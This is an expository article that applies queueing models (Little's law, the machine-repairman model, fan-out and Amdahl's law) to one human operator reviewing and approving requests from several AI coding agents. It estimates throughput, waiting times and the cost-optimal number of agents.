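# Queueing models of agents waiting on a single human operator

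## What does it mean to model one person and several agents as a queue?

Queueing theory is the mathematical study of waiting lines. A queueing model has sources that produce requests and a server that handles them. Given how often requests come and how long each one takes, the model predicts the length of the line, the wait, and the amount of work the server completes. When one person runs several AI agents, the agents are the sources and the person is the server. Each agent works alone for a while, then stops and joins the queue until the person answers a question, approves an action or reviews a result.

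A developer might have five coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, run commands and test the results with little supervision. At a given moment, three of the agents are running. One has finished its task, and the developer is reading its code. The fifth has stopped to ask whether it may delete some old records and is waiting for an answer.

Five agents is on the high side of ordinary practice. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their own research organization who regularly run coding agents side by side. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once. The most each person had ever run was between three and eight, except for one who described sending small issues to 20 cloud sessions. A participant who ran five or six at a time reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect".

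### The agent's cycle

The developer gave the agent a task at ten past ten, and it worked alone for 20 minutes before stopping to ask a question. The run time, Z, is the mean length of such a stretch between two requests to the operator, the one person who answers, approves or reviews. The agent is now a blocked agent, which means it cannot continue until the operator has dealt with its request. The operator is busy with other code, so the agent waits. Its waiting time, W, ends when the operator turns to the request. The review time, S, is the time the operator then takes to read the question, look at the records and type a reply. We use the same term for the time spent on approvals and reviews. The agent then runs again, so one full round lasts Z + W + S on average.

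The remaining quantities describe the whole arrangement and can be calculated from a log of the operator's morning. Suppose the operator spends 240 minutes of a five-hour morning handling 48 requests from the five agents. The number of agents, N, is 5, and the mean review time is 240 / 48 = 5 minutes. Throughput, X, is the number of requests the operator handles per unit of time, here 48 / 5 = 9.6 an hour. Utilization, U, is the share of the operator's time spent on requests, here 240 / 300 = 80%. If the agents finish 12 tasks in those five hours, the average number of requests per task, V, is 48 / 12 = 4, and the agents finish X / V = 2.4 tasks an hour.

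| Symbol | Meaning | Names in other fields | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | number of agents | number of sources | 5 |
| Z | run time | neglect time, think time | 20 minutes |
| W | waiting time | queueing time | 6.25 minutes (derived below) |
| S | review time | interaction time, service time | 5 minutes |
| X | throughput | output rate | 9.6 requests an hour |
| V | requests per task | visit ratio | 4 |
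| U | utilization | carried load | 80% |

### Two kinds of stop

A mean review time of five minutes can average two very different kinds of request. An agent may stop mid-run because it needs a permission or a piece of information, and such a stop is usually short. It may also stop because it has finished and someone has to read the work, which usually takes much longer. In the example, each task might involve three mid-run stops of two minutes each and one final review of 14 minutes. Each task would then take 20 minutes of the operator's time over four requests.

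Software for running several agents already distinguishes these events. *Agent view*, a documentation page for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes a screen that lists sessions under headings such as Needs input, Ready for review and Working. If a session is waiting on the user, a line such as "waiting 3m" shows the time since it stopped, which is W so far. Stops in mid-run also differ in how the user can respond. The user can answer a multiple-choice question from a side panel with a number key, but has to open the full session to respond to a permission prompt.

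People also review code and approve actions with different amounts of care. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked about the two tasks separately. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The survey relied on self-reports and did not time anyone, so it is only indirect evidence about S. It is consistent with an operator who approves a command in seconds and then spends a quarter of an hour reviewing the finished change.

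The agent is equally blocked in both cases. A two-minute question that arrives just after the operator starts a 14-minute review may wait the whole 14 minutes.

### The utilization law and Little's law

Two simple laws connect the symbols. The utilization law is U = X × S. In any period, the operator's busy time equals the number of requests completed multiplied by the mean time each one took; divide both sides by the length of the period and the law follows. In the example, 9.6 requests an hour at 5 minutes each come to 48 minutes in every 60, or 80%. Since U cannot exceed 1, throughput can never exceed 1/S, which is 12 requests an hour here, however many agents the operator starts. (The number of agents that would just reach this ceiling if none ever had to wait, (Z + S) / S, is the saturation point, N*, the subject of the next section.)

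Little's law also covers waiting. The average number of items in a system equals the rate at which items pass through it multiplied by the average time each one spends inside. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) proves this in a few lines. The total time that all items spend in the system during some period, divided by the length of the period, is the average number present. The same total divided by the number of items is the average time each one spent there. The total is the same for both averages because, as Little puts it, "An item in queue is also waiting." The proof doesn't assume any particular order of service or that conditions stay constant over the period.

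What counts as "the system" is a free choice, and different choices give different results. Draw the boundary around the whole cycle, so that all five agents are always inside it. Then

N = X × (Z + W + S).

With five agents and X at 0.16 requests a minute, a full round must last 5 / 0.16 = 31.25 minutes on average. The agent runs for 20 of those minutes and the operator works on its request for 5, so the mean waiting time W must be 6.25 minutes, and nobody has to measure it. If the boundary is drawn around only the blocked agents, their average number is X × (W + S) = 0.16 × 11.25 = 1.8, so the scene at half past ten, with two agents stopped, was close to typical. A boundary around the operator alone gives X × S = 0.8, which is the utilization law again.

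When W is found by subtraction, a small error in throughput can cause a much larger error in W. The chapter *Fundamental Laws* in *Quantitative System Performance* (Lazowska, Zahorjan and colleagues, 1984) gives the example of a computer that serves 64 users. Each user thinks for 30 seconds between requests, and the computer completes two requests a second, so a response takes 64/2 − 30 = 2 seconds. A model that puts throughput 5% too low gives 3.7 seconds, an error of 85%. The effect is smaller for the five agents, but the same 5% error would still raise the estimate of W from 6.25 minutes to about 7.9. A direct record of waiting times is therefore preferable where one exists.

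*The Operational Analysis of Queueing Network Models* (Denning and Buzen, 1978) derives both laws from measured quantities alone, without probability theory. Because the laws only relate measured quantities to each other, they cannot predict the effect of adding a sixth agent. Adding one changes both W and X, and one equation cannot determine two unknowns. A prediction needs a further assumption about when requests arrive and how long they take.

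### Closed and open queues

The most important of these assumptions is about where requests come from. In an open queue, requests keep arriving at the same rate no matter how many are already waiting, roughly as calls to a help line do. In a closed queue, a fixed number of sources make requests, and a source makes no new request while its last one is pending. *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications* (Sztrik, 2001) gives the examples of machines that need a repairman and of coal trains that share a single unloader and can't bring another load until they have been emptied.

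Agents that stop until the operator responds form a closed queue. With only five agents this matters a great deal, because each one that stops removes a fifth of the possible requests. If all five kept running, each would make a request every 20 minutes, for a total of 15 an hour, and the operator can handle at most 12. Because agents stop while they wait, an average of 3.2 are running, and the operator clears the 9.6 requests an hour that they make. The line can never hold more than five agents, whereas an open-queue model would predict that it grows without limit. Overload in a closed queue leaves agents idle, which is easy to overlook because the list of pending requests stays short.

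Recent work on human review of AI has mostly used open queues. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks AI drafts, with tasks arriving at a fixed average rate and waits growing without bound once the demand for human attention reaches the team's capacity. An open queue suits customer-support cases or legal files, since customers keep writing in even when reviewers are behind. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies an open queue with several operators to the actions that agents refer to a human. This is a fair approximation for hundreds of agents, because a few blocked ones barely reduce the flow of requests, but a poor one for one person with five agents. *SARC* also requires that an action count as denied if no operator can get to it in time, so a request can leave the queue unanswered, whereas in the closed models considered here an agent waits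 until the operator responds.

An operator can also accidentally turn part of a closed queue into an open one. If the operator gives a finished agent its next task immediately and puts off the review, the agent is no longer blocked, and the pile of unreviewed work can grow without limit. The models here assume that the operator reviews an agent's work before assigning the agent its next task.

Queueing theorists label their models with a code named after the statistician David Kendall. The first letter describes the times between arrivals, the second describes the service times, and the number is how many servers there are. M stands for memoryless and means that the times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that a review ends in the next minute is the same however long it has already lasted. G stands for general and allows any distribution. So M/M/1 is a queue with random arrivals,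 exponential service times and one server, and M/G/1 is the same queue with any distribution of service times. Both codes refer to open queues unless more symbols follow. Sztrik writes M/M/1//N and M/G/1//N for closed queues, where N is the number of sources and the first M describes how long each source goes between requests. Here, that time is an agent's run time. A later section gives the exact formula for M/M/1//N.

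### From factory machines to time-sharing

The closed queue with one human server is older than the computer industry. In textile mills and machine shops, one worker often tended several automatic machines, and when two stopped together, one stood idle until the worker got to it. Industrial engineers called this loss machine interference. They had reason to calculate it because workers on piece rates lost pay through stoppages they could not prevent. The Swedish engineer Conny Palm published an analysis of how to assign repairmen to automatic machines in 1947. Two papers in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* followed: Ashcroft's *The Productivity of Several Machines under the Care of One Operator* (1950) and Benson and Cox's *The Productivity of Machines Requiring Attention at Random Intervals* (1951).

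Computer scientists adopted the model in the 1960s. On a time-sharing system, many people at terminals shared one machine. Each thought for a while, typed a command and waited for the response, so the people were now the sources and the computer was the server. Denning and Buzen date the first successful use of such a model on a real computer to 1965, when Scherr applied the factory repairman model to MIT's time-sharing system. By 1971 Moore could predict response times on a similar system at Michigan to within 10%. With AI agents, the computers are the sources and the person is the server, as in the factory. The main difference from the factory is that approving a deletion or judging a piece of code takes more thought than restarting a machine.

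The accuracy of these models puzzled people at the time, because real service times are seldom exponential and jobs are not independent of one another. Denning and Buzen explain it by showing that the same equations follow from weaker conditions that an observer can check. One is that arrivals and completions nearly balance over the period. With five agents, the two counts can never differ by more than five, so this is almost guaranteed over a long day. Another is that the server's speed does not depend on the length of the queue, which is much less safe to assume when the server is human.

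### What the simplest models assume

The basic models take the operator's review speed as fixed, but there are reasons to expect load to slow reviews down or speed them up. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues returned to a session and could not remember what instructions it had received. Time spent recovering that context makes each review longer. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer under pressure does best to check fewer drafts and to check them less thoroughly, which would make reviews shorter and let more errors through.

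The models also assume that each agent's run time is independent of the others'. Eleven of the 14 developers in the interviews divided their code and tasks to keep agents from interfering with each other. When this fails, an agent may have to wait for another agent, or the operator may have to reconcile two sets of changes. One developer found that overlapping work in the same repository took longer than doing the jobs in sequence.

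Finally, the models assume that the operator notices every request at once. In practice, the interviewed developers often discovered that an agent had been waiting for some time for an answer to a question. They most often missed questions and errors, the signals that most needed a quick response. An agent can therefore wait while the operator is idle, which cannot happen in any of the queues described above. A waiting time measured from an agent's log includes the delay before the operator notices the request, whereas the formulas count only the time the operator spends on other agents' requests.

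## At what number of agents does one more add nothing?

The utilization law and Little's law limit how much a sixth agent can add, though they can't predict the exact amount. The limits assume only that the run time Z and the review time S don't change with the number of agents. Both times can follow any distribution. *Bounds on Performance*, another chapter of the textbook by Lazowska and colleagues, derives the limits for computers with several devices, and the algebra is shorter for a single operator.

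If agents work alone for 9 minutes on average (Z = 9) and then need the operator for 1 minute (S = 1), a single agent never waits for another. It completes a round every 10 minutes and makes 6 requests an hour.

### The limits on throughput

In the best case, no agent ever waits behind another. Each agent then completes a round in Z + S, so N agents make N / (Z + S) requests per unit of time. Here, two agents make 12 requests an hour and five make 30. The operator can handle at most 1/S requests per unit of time, here 60 an hour, so throughput is at most the smaller of N / (Z + S) and 1/S.

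In the worst case, an agent that stops always finds all the others ahead of it in the queue. It waits (N − 1) × S for them, spends S with the operator and then runs for Z, so a round lasts NS + Z and throughput is N / (NS + Z). For five agents, that is 5 requests every 14 minutes, or 21.4 an hour.

Nothing can push throughput lower than this as long as the operator starts on a request whenever there is one. Such an operator is idle only when no agent is stopped, which means that all N are running. But the agents run for only Z per request between them, so the operator's idle time per request cannot exceed Z/N. Each request therefore takes up at most S + Z/N of the operator's day, which gives the same lower limit. Together:

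N / (NS + Z) ≤ X ≤ the smaller of N / (Z + S) and 1/S.

| Agents (N) | Fewest requests an hour | Most requests an hour | Least time stopped per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 minute |
| 5 | 21.4 | 30 | 1 minute |
| 8 | 28.2 | 48 | 1 minute |
| 10 | 31.6 | 60 | 1 minute |
| 12 | 34.3 | 60 | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 41.4 | 60 | 11 minutes |

Both extremes are possible. Suppose ten agents always run for exactly 9 minutes and every review takes exactly 1. If the operator starts them a minute apart, each one stops just as the operator finishes with the one before, so neither the agents nor the operator ever wait. Now suppose the operator starts all ten together, reviews them one after another when they stop, and restarts them only after the last review. The operator works for 10 minutes while every agent is stopped, then waits 9 minutes while they all run. This change in timing alone cuts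 throughput from 60 requests an hour to 31.6.

Real arrangements fall between the two limits. For the developer with five coding agents, a run time of 20 minutes and a review time of 5 minutes, the limits were 6.7 and 12 requests an hour, and the logged rate was 9.6. The rate can fall below the lower limit if the operator overlooks requests, but it can't exceed the upper limit however the operator works.

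### The saturation point

The two upper limits meet where N / (Z + S) = 1/S. Solving for N gives the saturation point:

N* = (Z + S) / S.

In the example, N* is 10. With fewer than ten agents, the operator can run out of requests, and another agent can add as many as 6 requests an hour. Beyond ten, the operator's time is the limit, so with the regular timing just described, an eleventh agent adds nothing. When requests come at random times, ten agents sometimes leave the operator idle, so an eleventh still adds a little, and the gain from each further agent gradually shrinks.

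By Little's law, N = X × (Z + W + S). Since X is at most 1/S, a full round must last at least NS. An agent runs for Z of that time, so it is stopped for at least NS − Z in every round, counting both the wait and the review. That minimum is 3 minutes with 12 agents and 11 minutes with 20. Once the operator is always busy, each further agent adds S, here one minute, to every agent's round.

The number of agents running stops growing as well. When the operator handles 60 requests an hour and each is followed by a 9-minute run, nine agents are running on average, which is Z/S. If the operator has 20 agents, the other 11 are waiting or under review, and adding a twenty-first raises that number to 12.

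Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, reaches the same conclusion from experience with coding agents. Starting eight of them does not speed up the developer's judgment and only lengthens the queue of work waiting for it. Osmani advises matching the number of agents to the rate at which one can properly review their work, and puts that number at "a low single digit" for most people. By the formula, a saturation point of three or four means that an agent runs for only two or three times as long as its review takes. Osmani gives no timings to check this ratio, but it is plausible for work that needs careful reading.

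### From requests to tasks

If each task needs four requests (V = 4), the ceiling of 60 requests an hour becomes 15 finished tasks an hour. The saturation point stays at 10 agents, because each task now takes 36 minutes of running and 4 minutes of the operator's time, and (36 + 4) / 4 is still 10.

The product V × S is the operator's total time per task, which performance analysts call the demand. Here it is 4 minutes. Myers, in the lecture notes *Bounds on Performance* (not the textbook chapter of the same title), points out that demand can be easier to measure than V and S separately. If an operator has spent two hours on agents and 30 tasks are finished, the demand is 4 minutes, and nobody had to time individual approvals to calculate it.

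The demand should include the time spent handing out work. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who chooses how much effort to put into each project beyond a fixed setup time. If the AI is capable enough, the best choice is no further effort, and setup time alone limits the number of projects. In the example, 2 minutes to brief an agent on each new task would raise the demand to 6 minutes and lower the ceiling from 15 tasks an hour to 10. At the other extreme, a rule could require a human to read every line an agent writes. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) observes that this "simply caps agentic throughput at human review capacity".

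### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers reached the same saturation point by asking how many robots one person could control, a number they called fan-out. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich started with the share of a person's time that one robot demands. If the robot needs attention for an interaction time IT and can then do without it for a neglect time NT, that share is IT / (IT + NT). Fan-out is the inverse, (IT + NT) / IT, which is N* with S as the interaction time and Z as the neglect time. Each agent in the example takes a tenth of the operator's time, so the operator can handle ten.

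Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, obtained it by counting. While one robot runs unattended, the operator can fit in NT / IT interactions with others. If three fit, the operator can manage three more robots, and the original makes four. Hence

fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

They presented this as an upper bound for robots that are identical and independent, meaning that no robot's performance depends on another's. A robot's neglect time differs slightly from an agent's run time. A neglected robot may get gradually worse at its job, and its neglect time ends when its expected performance falls below a threshold that somebody has to choose. An agent that stops and asks needs no such threshold, because its run ends when it stops.

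The formula is also used without the "+ 1". *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) divides activity time, the time a robot makes progress after a command, by interaction time. A car moves while its driver steers, so its activity time includes the interaction and the result is NT / IT + 1, as before. If a machine stands still while someone sets it up, its activity time excludes the interaction and the result is NT / IT. For the agents in the example, that is 9 instead of 10. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of active robots when people had more than they could use. Both figures are right, because a busy operator with ten agents has nine running and one under review.

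Researchers still use the formula to plan experiments. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of one pilot supervising a fleet of drones, first timed three kinds of interaction: launching a drone after charging, replanning its route and taking manual control. The researchers added the three rates and found that each drone needed the pilot about once every 263 seconds. They also averaged the interaction times, giving more weight to the frequent kinds. A manual takeover lasted about 38 seconds, including 5 to grasp the drone's situation. They used the resulting estimate to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. The same averaging works for coding agents whose requests range from quick approvals to long reviews.

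*N** can also serve as a minimum. In *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023), one person takes over from a fleet of robot arms for the parts of a task that the software cannot manage, and the aim is to keep that person busy. While the operator handles one arm, the other N − 1 must produce work at least as fast as the operator completes it. The fleet therefore needs at least 1 plus the ratio of the operator's rate to a robot's rate. Since these rates are 1/S and 1/Z, the minimum equals N*. A larger fleet makes sense if idle robots are cheap and the person's time is expensive, and a smaller one if every waiting agent costs money or delays someone.

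### Faster agents

Suppose a new model does the same work in half the time, so Z falls from 9 minutes to 4.5, while each task still needs four one-minute reviews. The ceiling is still 60 requests an hour, or 15 tasks, because it equals 1/S and does not depend on Z. The saturation point drops to (4.5 + 1) / 1 = 5.5 agents. Five agents can now produce at most 54.5 requests an hour. A sixth raises that maximum to 60, and a seventh does not raise it further.

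The benefit of the faster model depends on how many agents the operator runs. An operator with three agents could go from at most 18 requests an hour to at most 32.7. An operator who already keeps ten agents in perfect rotation gets no more work done, because each agent finishes sooner but then waits at least 5.5 minutes per round instead of 1.

Olsen and Wood found that this number, called fan-out, fell as robots got faster. In their experiment, people guided simulated robots through mazes, and the researchers changed only the robots' speed. For the simplest type, which drove straight ahead until it hit something, doubling the speed cut the mean activity time from 7.21 to 3.51 and fan-out from 2.54 to 1.21. At triple speed, fan-out was 0.89, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. For a type that could bounce off obstacles, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 as the speed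 rose fivefold.

If the formula holds, dividing activity time by fan-out should give the same interaction time at every speed. For the simple robots, interaction time was 3.05 at the lowest speed and 3.09 at double that speed, but 3.67 at the highest. For the bouncing robots, it fell from 3.51 to about 2.5. Olsen and Wood attribute this fall to monitoring and switching, which take less time when fewer robots are active. The formula therefore predicted the direction of the effect and roughly its size, but interaction time was not quite constant, which a later section discusses.

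A high N* therefore does not by itself show that the agents are good. Olsen and Goodrich noted that anyone can lengthen a robot's neglect time by slowing the robot down. An operator who can run 20 slow agents may finish no more tasks than one who runs five fast ones.

*Bounds on Performance* describes how an insurance company nearly made an expensive mistake of this kind when replacing the computers at its branch sites. The company expected one candidate to be 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the old machine. The candidate's disk took 1.9 seconds per job instead of 4.0, but its processor took 5.1 seconds instead of 4.6. Because the processor was the bottleneck, the change would have lowered the maximum throughput. Further tests confirmed that the candidate was slower than the old machine with about 15 or more terminals in use, and the company bought a different model.

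### Aiming for 80%

Few people want to be busy every minute, so a natural compromise is to choose a target utilization and calculate the number of agents from it. Josh Moody published a calculator for this in 2026. For agents that run for 9 minutes and need 1 minute of review, it gives 8 agents for 80% utilization, which is 0.8 × N*.

The calculation leaves waiting out of the cycle. With waiting included, Little's law and the utilization law together give the number of agents for a chosen utilization:

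N = U × (Z + W + S) / S.

Moody's figure assumes that W is zero, because eight agents can keep the operator 80% busy only if no agent ever stops while the operator is dealing with another. The limits derived above put utilization between 47% and 80%, so the calculator's target is the maximum. With exponentially distributed run and review times, for example, the mean wait is 1.25 minutes. A round then lasts 11.25 minutes, and utilization is 8 / 11.25, or 71%. The operator handles about 43 requests an hour instead of the expected 48.

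This error is fairly harmless for the operator, who ends up with more free time than planned, but it matters more to someone counting on the output or on quick answers. The error also shrinks when the load is light. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robotics paper, uses a similar shortcut to estimate how busy one person would be with ten robots. On the most demanding of its four tasks, each robot needed 42 seconds of help per 1,365 seconds of running, so ten robots would keep the operator busy 31% of the time. The paper adds that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". Leaving out the wait changes little at 31%, because the operator is usually free when a robot calls, but at 80% the operator is usually busy.

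### Amdahl's law

Many developers know the limit on parallel agents in another form. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a program that must run in sequence limits the gain from extra processors. Electric's *Amdahl's law for AI agents* (2026), a company blog post, applies this to agents, with human judgment as the sequential part. If H is the human share of the work, the speed-up from N agents is

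1 / (H + (1 − H) / N),

and however large N becomes, it never exceeds 1/H. If a tenth of the work is human, the most anyone can gain is a factor of ten.

This gives the same ceiling as the queue if H is S / (Z + S), the operator's share of one agent's round when nobody waits, because 1/H is then N*. In the example, a single agent makes 6 requests an hour and N* is 10, so the ceiling is 60 requests an hour.

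For any finite number of agents, though, Amdahl's formula predicts much lower throughput. With ten agents it gives a speed-up of 5.3, or 31.6 requests an hour. This equals the lower limit N / (NS + Z) because the two expressions are algebraically the same. Amdahl was describing one job whose sequential and parallel parts alternate, so the other processors are idle during the sequential part. That matches the operator who restarts all ten agents together. An operator with ten separate tasks can review one while the other nine run, and Amdahl's formula does not account for this overlap.

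The formula therefore suits agents that share one job better than agents that each have their own. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports a test of the first case, in which researchers divided fixed tasks among teams of agents and timed them. Teams gained most on tasks that split into independent parts and almost nothing on tasks whose steps had to be done in order. The sequential part came from the tasks themselves, and no human operator was involved.

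Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, includes the person in the model by defining the sequential part as the fraction of decisions that an agent cannot predict from what it already knows of the person's intent. Liang also acknowledges a standard reply to Amdahl from the computer scientist John Gustafson, who argued that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* predicts that developers will likewise keep adding agents and work until coordination becomes the bottleneck. If there is always another task to hand out, tasks per hour is a more useful measure than the speed-up on a single job.

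A cap on speed-up can also mislead when agents get faster. Halving Z in the example raises H from 10% to 18% and lowers the cap from 10 to 5.5, but the ceiling is still 60 requests an hour. The cap falls because it is relative to one agent on its own, which now makes 10.9 requests an hour instead of 6.

H is easy to measure wrongly because it should include the time an agent spends in review but not the time it spends in the queue. With 20 of the original agents, each is stopped for at least 11 minutes in a 20-minute round, but only one of those minutes is review. Someone who calculated H from the agents' logs as the share of time spent stopped would get 55% and wrongly conclude that agents could never double the output.

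*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) uses the formula to work backwards from measured data. Developers using one kind of coding agent produced 2.09 times as many commits (saved changes to the code) but only 1.20 times as many releases. If Amdahl's law holds, the agents sped up about 32% of the path to a release, and even instant coding would raise releases by no more than 47%. This is an interpretation of the data, not a test of the law, because some value of H would fit almost any such pair of numbers. The other 68% includes everything that happens between writing code and releasing it, and human review is only part of that.

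## How long do agents wait when their requests come at random times?

Eight agents that run for 9 minutes and need 1 minute of review can produce anything from 28 to 48 requests an hour, depending on how often several of them stop at once. To narrow this down to one figure, we need an assumption about how the stops are spread over time. The machine-repairman model, M/M/1//N in Kendall's code, assumes that run times and review times are both memoryless, or exponentially distributed. (The next section tries other distributions.)

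### Counting the running agents

Let p(k) be the share of the day during which exactly k of the N agents are running. The count rises from k − 1 to k when the operator finishes a review and restarts an agent, which happens at a rate of 1/S whenever at least one agent is stopped. The count falls from k to k − 1 when one of the k running agents stops. Each of them stops at a rate of 1/Z, so together they stop at a rate of k/Z. Over a long period the count must go up from k − 1 to k as often as it comes back down, give or take one. Hence

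p(k − 1) / S = p(k) × k / Z, for k = 1, 2, ..., N.

Each share therefore follows from the one before it: p(k) = p(k − 1) × (Z/S) / k. Working up from zero gives

p(k) = p(0) × (Z/S)^k / k!,

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The shares must add up to 1, which fixes p(0). The lecture notes *Machine-repairmen problem* set out the same derivation for a factory.

With two agents and Z/S = 9, the shares of time with zero, one and two agents running are in the ratio 1 : 9 : 40.5. Both agents are running 40.5 / 50.5 = 80.2% of the time, and the operator is busy the other 19.8%. Two agents that never had to wait for each other would keep the operator busy 20% of the time, so the interference at this level is tiny.

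The formula for p(k) is a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of random events, with mean Z/S and cut off at N. To see why, imagine an operator with an endless supply of stopped agents. As with any operator who is always busy, nine are running on average, but the count drifts up and down around nine with a standard deviation of 3. With only ten agents, the count can go no higher than ten. The operator is idle only when all N agents are running, so

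U = 1 − p(N).

### A recursion for a spreadsheet

Factorials soon become very large, and it is easier to add one agent at a time. Write B(N) for the operator's idle share with N agents. With no agents the operator is always idle, so B(0) = 1. After that, Sztrik gives a recursion that in the present symbols reads

B(N) = Z × B(N − 1) / (N × S + Z × B(N − 1)).

This is the Erlang B formula, which telephone engineers use to find the share of calls lost because all N lines are busy. Here, a running agent corresponds to a busy line.

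In a spreadsheet, column A contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, B1 contains 1, D1 contains Z and D2 contains S. The formula =$D$1\*B1/(A2\*$D$2+$D$1\*B1) goes in B2 and is copied down. Utilization is 1 minus the value in column B, and throughput is utilization divided by S. The formula's denominator is the mean length of a full round, so subtracting Z and S from it gives the waiting time W.

The recursion can also predict how a sixth agent would affect the developer with five, which the utilization law and Little's law could not. For a run time of 20 minutes and a review time of 5, it predicts that with five agents the developer's utilization is 80% and the mean wait is 6.2 minutes, close to the figures in the example log. A sixth agent raises throughput from 9.6 to 10.6 requests an hour. At four requests per task, the developer finishes one more task about every four hours, but the mean wait for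 every agent rises to 9.0 minutes.

### What each further agent adds

The table again uses a run time of 9 minutes and a review time of 1 minute, so the saturation point N* is 10.

| Agents (N) | Utilization | Requests an hour | Added by the last agent | Mean wait (minutes) | Chance of finding the operator free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 48% | 28.5 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 61% |
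| 8 | 71% | 42.7 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 36% |
| 10 | 83% | 49.9 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 22% |
| 11 | 88% | 52.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 17% |
| 12 | 92% | 55.0 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 12% |
| 15 | 98% | 58.8 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 3% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 60.0 | 0.05 | 10.0 | 0.1% |

The gain from each added agent shrinks well before the saturation point. The eighth agent adds over a quarter less than the first, and the eleventh adds less than half as much as the first. The gain does not change abruptly at ten agents. Agents 11 to 15 together still add 8.9 requests an hour, while agents 16 to 20 add only 1.2.

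The cut-off is gradual because the number of running agents fluctuates. To be busy nearly all the time, the operator needs enough agents to cover the average number running, Z/S, plus the usual swings above it. Two standard deviations are about enough for the swings, which gives a total of Z/S + 2 × √(Z/S). Here that is 9 + 6 = 15 agents, which keep the operator busy 98% of the time. For the developer with Z/S = 4, it is 4 + 4 = 8 agents and 97%.

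At the saturation point, the operator still has some free time. In the model, utilization there is between 79% and 83% for any N* from 2 to 10. It rises slowly for larger fleets, because random variation matters less in a large group, and reaches 93% at an N* of 100.

Each task takes longer as agents are added. A task with four requests takes 40 minutes if its agent is the only one, 48 minutes with ten agents, 61 with fifteen and 80 with twenty. Going from fifteen agents to twenty means the operator handles about one more request an hour, but every task takes nearly 20 minutes longer.

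### How long a particular agent waits

An agent that stops can only queue behind the other agents. Sztrik proves that it finds, on average, as many agents already stopped as an outside observer would see in a system with N − 1 agents. *Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Computer Systems And Communication Networks* (Pattipati, 2004) uses this result to calculate the average wait without any probabilities. With seven agents, an average of 1.25 are stopped at any time. In a system of eight, an agent that stops therefore finds an average of 1.25 ahead of it and waits an average of 1.25 × S, or 1.25 minutes. The review already in progress counts in full because, with exponential times, a half-finished review has as long to go, on average, as a new one.

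Sztrik also derives the whole distribution of waits for an operator who takes requests in the order they came. Let F(n; m) be the chance that a Poisson count with mean m is at most n, which spreadsheets have as a built-in function. The chance of waiting longer than t is then

F(N − 2; (Z + t) / S) / F(N − 1; Z / S).

With ten agents, the mean wait is 2 minutes, but 22% of requests don't wait and 11% wait more than 5 minutes. Someone who needs a particular result may therefore wait much longer than the mean. With five agents, fewer than 1% of requests wait more than 5 minutes, and with fifteen, almost half do.

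### Choosing the number of agents by price

Each additional agent adds some finished work, so the model can't determine the best number of agents without values for finished work, agent time and delay. Another agent is worth adding if the extra finished work is worth more than the extra agent time and delay.

A price for agent time has to include tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a fee of $0.08 an hour for a hosted agent, on top of its tokens, which the company does not charge while the agent waits for a message or a confirmation. The tokens usually cost far more than this fee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough estimate for heavy users. In mid-August, the median researcher at the company used over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used over $7,000, so the average must have been at least $940. For each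 eight-hour day of human work, agents ran for 3.1 such days, or about 25 hours, so an hour of running cost at least $38.

We assume that an agent costs $40 an hour to run, so a 9-minute run costs $6. We also assume that a finished task is worth $64 and needs four requests, with one run for each. The four runs cost $24, which leaves $40, or $10 per request. Each hour a task waits in the queue is assumed to cost another $40, perhaps because a customer needs the result. We leave out the operator's salary because it is the same for any number of agents.

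The eleventh agent adds 2.83 requests an hour, worth $28.30. Those requests take 28.3 minutes of running and review. An extra agent adds 60 minutes of agent time to every hour, so the other 31.7 minutes must be extra waiting, by the new agent or the others. At $40 an hour, that waiting costs $21.10, which is less than the added requests are worth. The twelfth agent adds $22.60 of work but $24.90 of waiting, so the operator should stop at eleven.

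The answer depends on the price of waiting and on how the provider charges. The last column below assumes that the operator pays $40 for every hour an agent exists, including the time it is stopped, as they might for a rented machine.

| Price of an hour's waiting | Best N if only running time costs money | Best N if all time costs money |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | no limit | 11 |
| $20 | 13 | 10 |
| $40 | 11 | 9 |
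| $100 | 9 | 8 |

If waiting costs nothing, adding another agent is always worthwhile in the model, because each one adds a little to the work done. But waiting usually does cost something. An agent's provider can keep the text the agent has already read in a cache, which makes it much cheaper to read again. According to Anthropic's price list, the standard cache lasts five minutes after its last use. For the model Claude Opus 5.5, reading 200,000 tokens from the cache costs 4 cents, and storing them again after the cache has expired costs $1. Counting both wait and review, 19% of stops last longer than fiveminutes with ten agents, and 60% do with fifteen. If each agent has 200,000 tokens to reread, this adds about $9 an hour with ten agents and $34 with fifteen, unless the operator pays for a cache that lasts longer.

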